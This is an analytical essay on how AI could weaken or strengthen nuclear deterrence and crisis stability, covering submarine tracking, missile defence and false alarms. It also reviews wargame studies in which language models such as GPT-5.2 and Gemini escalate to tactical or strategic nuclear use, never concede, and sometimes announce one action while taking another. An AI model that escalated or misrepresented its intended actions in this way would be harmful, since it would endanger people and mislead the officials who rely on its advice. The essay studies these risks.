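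AI might also cause so much unemployment or unrest that leaders look for a foreign enemy. Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 during an economic crisis. However, studies of whether trouble at home leads to war abroad have produced mixed results, and fighting a nuclear power to win back popularity would be very dangerous.

The remaining two dangers are accidents caused by military AI and bad advice from systems that help leaders make decisions. Governments have survived many military accidents because someone had time to find out what had happened, as when an American plane strayed into Soviet airspace in 1962. Human oversight protects against bad advice as long as officials have other sources of information and are willing to overrule the software. An AI race could weaken both protections by pushing armed forces to react faster and to use systems before testing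 them properly.

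## Whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons discourage an attack only if the victim could still retaliate with its own after absorbing a nuclear strike. This ability is called second-strike capability. If both sides have it, a government that strikes first can expect to lose its own cities.

Governments protect this capability by making some of their weapons hard to find or destroy. The United States keeps nuclear missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, and also has bombers. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks. Britain relies on submarines and keeps at least one on patrol at all times, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

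A small arsenal can be enough to deter an invasion. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win such a crisis if it cares more about the outcome. A country that used AI to become much richer or improve its conventional forces would therefore gain limited power over a nuclear-armed rival, unless AI also took away the rival's ability to retaliate.

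### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

The most direct way to prevent retaliation is to destroy every weapon before anyone can launch it. Weapons on submarines are the hardest to find. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that seawater blocks radar, the search area is tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

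AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals that people would miss, such as sounds, the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull and the slight wake on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a country with a large lead in AI could build enough radar and laser satellites to locate submarines, and enough underwater drones to follow them. But radar detects wakes only in some conditions, and lasers need clear weather and reach only about 200 metres down. The attacker would also have to track every submarine at once and destroy them all within minutes, because a single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

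The defender can jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers or keep its own submarines in well-protected waters near home, though these measures may take time to adopt. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, according to Winter-Levy, it could not have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal in one attack.

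AI is probably more useful against mobile launchers on land. Analysts already have more satellite images than they can examine, and software could learn to recognise launchers from photographs of military parades. This would reduce the area an attacker had to bombard. But the attacker would still have to find all the launchers at about the same time, while crews moved them at night or hid them in tunnels. Decoy trucks and netting over roads would make the search harder, and neither requires advanced AI.

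### Missile defence

An attacker with good missile defences could miss a few of the enemy's weapons in a first strike and still intercept any that were launched in response. The defences would have to detect each launch, pick out the real warheads, predict their paths and hit them, all within about 30 minutes. AI could help directly with the first three steps, and might help with the last by improving interceptor designs. But it would need reliable data on the enemy's decoys, and the enemy could make its missile tests deliberately misleading.

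An interceptor's cost matters as much as its accuracy. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. Pimpale argues that AI could reverse this by cutting the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while a rival with weaker AI still pays $1 million per missile.

Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold fall in costs would be difficult to achieve. At two American rocket companies, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would require production to become much cheaper too. Pimpale expects this for some components, because design and testing make up most of their price.

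Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel long distances underwater, and Fearon points out that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy country.

### Command networks

An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars and command posts. Winter-Levy considers a cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken such a network. Such an attack would probably only delay retaliation, so the attacker would have to find and destroy the weapons before the defender restored communications.

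Governments can isolate nuclear command networks from the internet, run several of them on different software and give crews printed codes. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the government. An attacker can't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack.

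### Why almost perfect is not enough

Suppose a state has 100 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, five survive. If the outcome for each weapon is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survives | Arsenal needed for ten survivors on average |
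|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 100 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 200 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 10,000 |

Missile defence could stop a few missiles that survived a first strike. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the same argument, Pimpale puts American defences at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If five missiles with one warhead each survived, the United States could fire eight interceptors at each and would have about a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all. But if each missile also released nine convincing decoys, the United States would have 50 objects to hit with only 44 interceptors. A single surviving submarine could overwhelm the system even without decoys.

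Strategists disagree about whether an attacker would need to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that even a few surviving weapons would make victory meaningless. American policy has long put more value on limiting the damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. AI could therefore affect how much risk a president is willing to take, even if it falls well short of disarming a rival.

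The weakest assumption in the calculation is that each weapon survives or fails independently, because weapons can fail together. A cyberattack on a command network might disable all 100 or none of them. If it had a 95 per cent chance of working, the average number of survivors would still be five, but the chance that none survived would be 95 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent. A new way to detect submarines could expose a whole fleet. Pimpale reports that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison during peacetime, so a surprise attack might catch most of them at once.

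When weapons share a weakness, a failed attack can also leave all of them intact. In the cyberattack example, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 100 weapons survive. Having different kinds of weapon protects a state against a single breakthrough better than having more of the same kind. Suppose an attacker has separate methods against silos, mobile launchers and submarines, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying the whole group. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all three methods work is 0.8^3, or 51 per cent. It could be as high as 80 per cent if the methods depended on the same AI system and therefore succeeded or failed together.

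### Could superintelligence find a way?

Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive even superintelligence. A disarming attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. He therefore doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. Even without equally advanced AI, the defender would have many ways to respond and could make some choices at random. If a general tosses a coin to choose between two plans, for example, no computer can predict the result.

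Others are less confident than Fearon. Rendall and colleagues cite Aschenbrenner, as well as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who worry that very advanced AI could find hidden weapons or build a near-perfect missile defence. They also cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who think a superintelligence would have powers people traditionally ascribe to gods. On this view, we may be no better at guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state than a gorilla is at guessing how humans might defeat it.

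The gorilla comparison is a reason to doubt firm limits on what a superintelligence could do, but it doesn't show that any particular attack would work. Fearon's coin toss shows that a random choice can hide where a submarine will go next, but not where it is now. His argument about testing is stronger because it applies however clever the attacker's AI is. Leaders might still trust an untested plan if the system that produced it had been right about everything else.

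Much depends on how quickly the defender can adapt. New satellites and interceptors take years to build, and rivals would notice them. Winter-Levy is more concerned about AI that suddenly lets a country learn much more from intelligence it already collects, because rivals might not know they needed to move or hide their weapons. Fearon's conclusion therefore looks sound if AI improves gradually, but less so if one country gains a large lead in secret.

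The attacker's leaders would still have to be willing to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons. Pimpale suggests that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might weaken the moral objection. But if the estimate were wrong, the attacker could lose millions of its own people.

### What governments do when they fear for their arsenals

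A government that wrongly believes its weapons are vulnerable may behave like one whose weapons really are. In the example with 100 weapons, a state that believes its rival can destroy 90 per cent of them expects ten to survive. If it comes to believe the rival can destroy 95 per cent, it will expect only five. It would need 200 weapons to get back to ten, and its rival might then build more too.

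Other responses are cheaper but could be more dangerous. A state can spread its weapons out, drive its mobile launchers faster or let more junior officers order a launch, all of which make accidents more likely. It can also plan to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. This protects the missiles, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. A state might also attack its rival's AI projects before they threatened its arsenal.

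Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that leaders who understand the risks of AI may become more cautious about using it for early warning or attack. There is little evidence so far on whether fear is more likely to make leaders cautious or reckless.

Nuclear states are already strengthening their arsenals. Kristensen and Korda estimate that military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The world total, which includes retired warheads, is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling them.

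China's arsenal grew from about 600 to 620 warheads during 2025. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes it as heading for around 1,500 by 2035, which would mean adding an average of almost 100 a year, five times the rise in 2025. China's preparations to use its weapons quickly may matter more than the total. The Pentagon says China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. China stores most of its warheads away from their missiles, but Kristensen and Korda think it may now have deployed up to 34. It is also developing an early-warning system that could let it launch before an attack reached its silos.

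Russia's new weapons are the clearest example of a state responding to fears for its deterrent. Fearon links the Poseidon torpedo partly to Russian concern about American missile defences after the United States left the treaty that limited them. Those defences are still far too weak to stop a large Russian attack, but Russia launched a submarine to carry Poseidon in November 2025.

None of this shows that AI is causing the build-up. Kristensen and Korda also mention ageing equipment, corporate lobbying and the lack of treaties, but think the most important reason may be that every nuclear state wants a secure second strike. If so, governments that came to see AI as a threat to their weapons would probably build up their arsenals too.

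The United States and Russia are now less restrained because New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that no talks were under way. Russia had offered to keep the main limits, while the United States wanted a better deal that included China. Schwartz and Horowitz mostly blame Russia for the treaty's expiry.

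In late September the Kremlin complained that arms control talks with the US should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). President Trump has since pressed for a three-way treaty with Russia and China. China is resisting, partly because its arsenal is much smaller, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). The three countries' leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but their statement sets no limits on weapons.

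Well before New START expired, the United States and Russia had stopped telling each other how many long-range weapons they had deployed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sharing data, and the United States then withheld its own figures. Without a new treaty to restore data sharing, each country has to rely on its own intelligence and may build extra weapons in case its estimates are wrong.

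## How AI could affect decisions in a crisis

AI could make nuclear war more likely by changing what leaders believe in a crisis or how long they have to think, even if it is never used to destroy missiles. To respond to a possible attack, a government has to detect it, work out what is happening, compare its options and give an order. Software can help with each step, for example by searching satellite and radar data for signs of a launch, combining reports into a picture of what the enemy is doing and recommending a response. It can also control drones or cyber defences that react before anyone has given approval.

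In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) distinguish automated self-defence, in which a machine's reaction starts a war, from decision support, in which people decide after seeing a machine's predictions or advice. They expect AI to soon play a direct part in decisions about going to war, since intelligence agencies already use it to collect and analyse the information behind those decisions.

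### A false alarm in 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported that it was a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently caused the error.

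Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so we can't be sure that he prevented a war. But he had a few minutes to assess the warning, and he used them to weigh several reasons for doubting it.

More accurate software would reduce false alarms, but it would not make every alarm believable. The table shows the chance that an alarm is real if a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks. That chance depends on how often the system gives false alarms and how likely an attack was beforehand.

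| Chance of an attack that day | If 1 day in 1,000 brings a false alarm | If 1 day in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (an ordinary day) | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 (a severe crisis) | 91% | 99% |

On an ordinary day, almost every alarm is false, even with the better system. In a severe crisis, officials would have good reason to believe the same alarm, so a false one would be much more dangerous. The numbers are also based on the assumption that false alarms are no more common in a crisis, but unusual troop movements and enemy hacking could cause more of them. Officers who have never seen a system fail may also be less willing than Petrov was to doubt it.

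### Less time to decide

AI Frontiers estimates that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of a missile attack and choose a response. It argues that hypersonic glide weapons could cut this to under 10 minutes. These weapons use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so the defender detects them later, even though they don't fly much faster than ordinary long-range missiles.

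That estimate probably overstates the loss for a country with good warning satellites, which can detect the heat of a launch whatever weapon the rocket carries. The loss is greater for ground radar because glide weapons fly lower and stay below the horizon for longer. A government might therefore still get its first warning on time but have to wait longer for radar, the second source that could show the warning was false and that Petrov partly relied on.

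Extra time lets people discard bad ideas. According to AI Frontiers, leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first proposals they hear, and American officials suggested many of their most dangerous options early in the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy had almost a week between learning of the Soviet missiles and announcing his response. On the first day most of his advisers favoured air strikes, but he eventually chose a naval blockade. The Americans didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

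AI can also save time. If software compares satellite and radar data in one minute instead of six, leaders gain five minutes to think. They lose those minutes if a rival's weapons arrive five minutes sooner, or if commanders start to expect a decision five minutes earlier.

### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to trust and follow a computer's output even when there are reasons to doubt it. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, which left little time to look for another explanation, and they fired, killing both airmen. Trust in the machine was one cause, but the jet's identification signal had probably also failed.

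Language models could make this bias worse because their answers read as if they were carefully reasoned. Erskine and Miller argue that people who mistake this fluency for judgement will be more willing to defer to a model, and may feel less responsible for what follows. They also claim that such systems only imitate reasoning, which is disputable now that AI can prove hard mathematical theorems. But the danger remains even if models can reason, because a system that reasons very well about mathematics can still give confident advice about a foreign leader's intentions based on poor information.

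The information may also be deliberately false. AI Frontiers reports that in recent Chinese wargames, each side has practised using its AI to distort what the other sees, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online. A forged video that experts expose within an hour can still do harm if a government believes it has only 10 minutes to respond.

True reports can also cause trouble if leaders receive too many of them. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current AI systems could overwhelm leaders with information and amplify people's existing blind spots.

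### When automated systems meet

When two sides' automated systems interact, they can produce a result that neither side intended. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and American share prices fell steeply and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. A five-second pause in trading one important contract helped stop the fall. An exchange can pause trading for everyone, but nobody can do the same for rival armed forces, so each would have to stop its own systems and trust the other to do likewise.

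Erskine and Miller give the examples of automatic responses to cyberattacks and escalating encounters between autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles. Armed forces can test their own systems against each other but not against a rival's, because governments keep their military AI secret. AI Frontiers therefore predicts that opposing systems will first meet in a real confrontation. Rules that stop a machine from firing without permission would limit the damage, but commanders have a reason to relax these rules if they fear losing drones while waiting for permission.

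### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Researchers have used wargames to study how language models might behave in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4, and found that all of them escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies.

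In the best-known recent experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads but 16 army divisions, while the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

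On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and chose the one it would actually take, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities.

Payne also added accidents to the games. Each nuclear-level action, including a threat, had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming an action one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. If the chance were 10 per cent each time, ten such actions would produce at least one accident in 65 per cent of cases. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games.

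The models nearly always threatened to use nuclear weapons and often used them on the battlefield, but they rarely attacked cities. Payne reports battlefield ("tactical") use in 95 per cent of games and threats of a strategic attack in 76 per cent. The first figure may be slightly too high, because it counts every action at or above the level of a tactical strike, including two levels that are threats against cities. The table gives each model's results as a share of its 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

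| Most severe actions | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice. In one game, it had mostly shown restraint for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", which the accident turned into an all-out attack. Gemini, its opponent, had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons.

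Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. Nine of the 21 games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. It reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its appearances without a deadline and in all of them with one. Claude did better without a deadline, winning all six of its games against other models, compared with two of six with a deadline.

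Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. After nuclear-level actions, including threats, the other side reduced its level of force only 25 per cent of the time. For actions at the tactical level or above, Payne gives two different figures, 18 per cent and 14 per cent. Explicit threats ("if you do this, I will do that") worked in 77 of 285 cases.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action they chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of their moves.

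### How far the results depend on the game

The game's rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Ending the crisis peacefully did not count toward victory. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a first tactical strike made later threats more valuable. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. A person trying to win might also have made no concessions.

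Twenty-one games are too few for precise conclusions. GPT-5.2 won six games out of eight, but if those eight were a random sample, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 97 per cent. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the others, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from effects of the scenario, such as a threatened coup. Newer models have since replaced all three that he tested.

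In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) used different rules from Payne's and got a different result. Their AI players controlled two nuclear powers with a border dispute, chose their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. The players avoided war, even when one side was given new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when one side had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times and acknowledge that they can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer another explanation for AI escalation, which is that models learn from a literature with far more writing about coercion than about calming a crisis.

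The largest recent test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026). They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers and to make nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Each question was a single multiple-choice decision, so the models never had to respond to an opponent over many turns.

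*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested the opposite extreme, using a board game in which nine models advised a country that could destroy its rival without risking retaliation. The models had instructions to win, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or morality. Most of them recommended a launch almost every time, even when their side was already winning.

All three of these recent studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended a launch in 93 to 100 per cent of Touchent's runs, reached the tactical level in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's games, and chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. The tests measure different things, but the results vary too widely to support any simple claim that the model is peaceful or warlike.

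### Advice that changes with the wording

A human adviser's opinion should not change just because someone repeats a question. Jensen and colleagues asked AI models every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who asked only once would not see this disagreement.

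The models' advice also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies, but the effect of language is harder to defend. When Touchent kept the question in English but told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in Japanese instead of English, its rate of recommending an unnecessary launch fell from 93 to 37 per cent. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, finds that models also became more coercive when the scenario presented taking territory as a current opportunity.

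The tone of AI advice may not show how severe the advice is. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same crisis exercises as groups of university students. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, yet all six chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students also escalated, but moderately. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second.

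In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) argues that wargames using language models should not influence military plans or crisis responses without safety evidence that others can audit. One reason is that the same model may both play a country and decide what that country's actions achieve, so the model's mistaken beliefs about war could go unchallenged. Matlin would instead use such games to find faults in AI advisers, a more modest use that the results so far support.

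### Who decides to launch

In a June 2026 reply to the alarm over Payne's study, AI Frontiers argued that experiments like his focus on the wrong danger, because no leader would hand over a decision to use nuclear weapons to AI. Politicians trust their own judgement and would face public anger if they gave up the decision. Authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share power, and in China the authority to order a launch belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission. AI would also be unsuited to the job, since an enemy could feed it misleading data and nobody has fought a nuclear war it could learn from. Researchers examined more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI and found none for nuclear decisions, although the collection contained no classified documents.

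According to the commentary, the real dangers are arms racing, mistaken beliefs and shorter decision times, all of which affect what people choose. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne largely agrees about launch authority, writing that nobody is giving nuclear codes to ChatGPT. He writes that his results matter because models are starting to advise human strategists.

The argument is persuasive about ordinary conditions but weaker for a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed to pass on a launch order if nuclear explosions had cut off the leadership. Perimeter reportedly still depended on officers in a bunker, but it shows that a government may accept considerable automation to make retaliation certain. Payne also cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats can be more believable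 because they leave people less control. That would give a government a reason to automate its threats or to pretend it had done so.

Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear states, out of nine, that have made some commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and American and Chinese leaders returned to the subject in 2026. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 also states a policy of keeping a human in the loop.

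The other two are Israel, which doesn't officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. "Automatic" could mean that officers have orders to launch, rather than that a machine would do it.

These promises are hard to check, because a government would not let a rival inspect its command software. They also leave a large gap, because a president could personally order a launch after seeing a warning that AI produced, an assessment that AI wrote and three options that AI selected. The United States, Britain and France narrowed this gap in 2022, when they promised human control over actions critical to "informing" nuclear decisions as well as carrying them out. That wording still allows AI to do much of the analysis, as long as a person remains involved.

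### Could AI make leaders more careful?

Small changes to an AI adviser can make it much less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues with one small model. The model's average escalation score fell by 57 per cent when they asked it to think about ways to reduce tension before it acted, and by 48 per cent when they made its answers less random. They ran each version only ten times and didn't test whether the players still achieved their countries' aims, so the more cautious model may not have made better decisions.

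Rivals can also exploit an adviser's caution. In Payne's open-ended games, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and they escalated against it. A government might therefore reject an adviser that always recommended restraint, especially if it thought a rival knew what the adviser would recommend.

AI might help more by getting leaders to consider more possibilities. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, the researcher Leo Keay describes running hundreds of simulations of possible wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Countries in the simulations tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a regional war, before their own survival was at stake, and nuclear use usually stayed limited. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players. He doesn't treat the results as predictions. He thinks they are useful because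 they show leaders many ways a crisis could develop, so that leaders rely less on one simple story about how it will end.

Simulations of nuclear war would work best before a crisis, when officials have time to question the assumptions. But leaders who had seen hundreds of simulated wars stay limited might become more willing to risk a real one, even though there is no real case to check the simulations against.

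During a crisis, the most useful AI might be one that looks for reasons to doubt a warning. It could check whether sunlight, a software fault or a military exercise would explain the same data, as Petrov had to do in his head. It could also run a question many times and show officials how much the answers differed. Unlike better weapons, a tool that catches false alarms makes both rivals safer when both have it, because neither gains from the other launching by mistake. How much it helped would depend on whether leaders were willing to wait for the answer, which is easier if they believe their weapons would survive an attack.

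## How AI could help prevent war and restrain arms races

Rivals who would both lose from a war may still fight one because they misjudge each other, distrust each other's promises, fail to find a settlement or feel too vulnerable to wait. AI might help with all four problems, but each would need different tools, and several of those tools don't exist yet.

| Cause of war | AI tool | What people have shown | What is still a proposal |
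|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Image analysis, forecasting | Software finds military sites in satellite images and matches professional forecasters on public questions | Reliable warning of a great-power war |
| Mistrust | Verification, commitment | Satellites and seismometers can check some nuclear limits, with software sorting the data | Checking limits on AI training; promises that an AI system enforces |
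| Failed bargaining | Mediation | AI drafts statements that small groups of citizens accept | Settling disputes between governments |
| Vulnerability | Defensive technology | Engineers have proved that some small programs are free of whole classes of flaws | Protecting a country's main networks and industries |

An AI tool that works in a laboratory may still fail when used between rival states. One side may try to fool it, or refuse to trust it because the other side built it. The tool may also help an attacker, and even a correct answer will not help if leaders ignore it.

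### Seeing what a rival is doing

Software can search satellite images much faster than people can. In 2017 researchers at the University of Missouri trained a neural network to find anti-aircraft missile sites in images covering about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. A search by eye took about 60 hours, while checking the network's suggestions took 42 minutes and was just as accurate, at about 90 per cent.

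The people who built those sites weren't trying to fool a neural network. In 1973 Egypt held so many exercises near the Suez Canal that Israeli analysts took the preparations for a real attack to be another exercise. Israel had also called up reserves that May for an attack that never came, which made its leaders slower to call them up again in October. Software trained on the earlier exercises could easily have made the same mistake as the analysts.

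Commercial satellites help with trust, because rival governments and outsiders can buy pictures of the same place from several companies. The harder problem is that software that can count a rival's mobile missile launchers can also help target them. The START treaty of 1991 dealt with this by letting each side ask the other, a limited number of times a year, to display launchers at particular bases. Satellites could then count the launchers without following them all the time. AI that tracked them continuously would count them more accurately, but their owner would be less secure.

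### Forecasting wars

AI has caught up with very good human forecasters. In February, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues described its accuracy on world events as comparable to experts' in *AI and International Security* (2026), written for OpenAI. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines (Agence France-Presse, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

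Questions in forecasting contests are resolved within weeks or months, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes. Wars between great powers are too rare for that. Suppose one system puts the yearly chance of such a war at 1 per cent and another at 2 per cent. The chance of 50 years of peace is 61 per cent if the first is right and 36 per cent if the second is, so even 50 years of peace would barely help us decide which system to believe.

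Systems that forecast conflict have a related weakness. Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, which predicts deaths from fighting in each country up to three years ahead. Such systems are good at predicting that a war will continue, because recent violence is the best sign of more violence. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting outbreaks in countries without recent violence the "hard problem". They found that news reports contain some useful signals, but forecasts of these outbreaks are still much less accurate. Predicting a war between the United States and China would be an extreme example of this problem.

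Better forecasts could still help with smaller questions, such as whether a rival will respond to a naval exercise with one of its own. A government could forecast how a rival would react to several policies and avoid the most dangerous one. But it could also use the forecasts to work out how much it could take from the rival without provoking a war, and it might take more risks if it trusted them too much.

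Leaders may also reject a correct forecast. In late 2021 American officials concluded that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and they warned their allies and then the public. Many French and German officials doubted it. The warning didn't stop Vladimir Putin either, since he already knew his own plans. One security leader whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed about AI complained of a "visceral belief gap", in which officials have the information but don't feel that it is true. The interviewees recommended letting officials experiment with the technology themselves. That seems sensible for forecasting tools, because an official who has watched a system's forecasts for two years has some basis for judging the next one.

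### Why most alarms may be false

A treaty can reduce mistrust if each side can check that the other is keeping to it. AI would make it cheaper to watch many places at once, but rare violations are hard to tell apart from honest mistakes.

Suppose a treaty limits the size of AI training runs and covers 1,000 data centres, 10 of which break the rules in a given year. Monitoring software flags 90 per cent of the violating sites and 5 per cent of the compliant ones.

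| | Violators flagged | Honest sites flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Software, then a separate check that is equally accurate | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Software alone, if violators learn to hide and it catches only 30% | 3 | 49.5 | 6% |

About 85 per cent of the alarms from software with these error rates are false, even though the rates sound good. If a government treated every alarm as proof of cheating, the treaty could create more mistrust than it removed. A second check solves most of this problem, but only if it makes different mistakes. A similar model run on the same images would probably repeat the first model's errors, so the second check should use other evidence, such as electricity records or a visit by inspectors.

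But inspections are limited, and the New START treaty, for example, allowed each side only 18 a year. If inspectors visited 18 of the roughly 58 flagged sites at random, they would reach about three of the nine violators. That might still deter cheating if getting caught had serious consequences.

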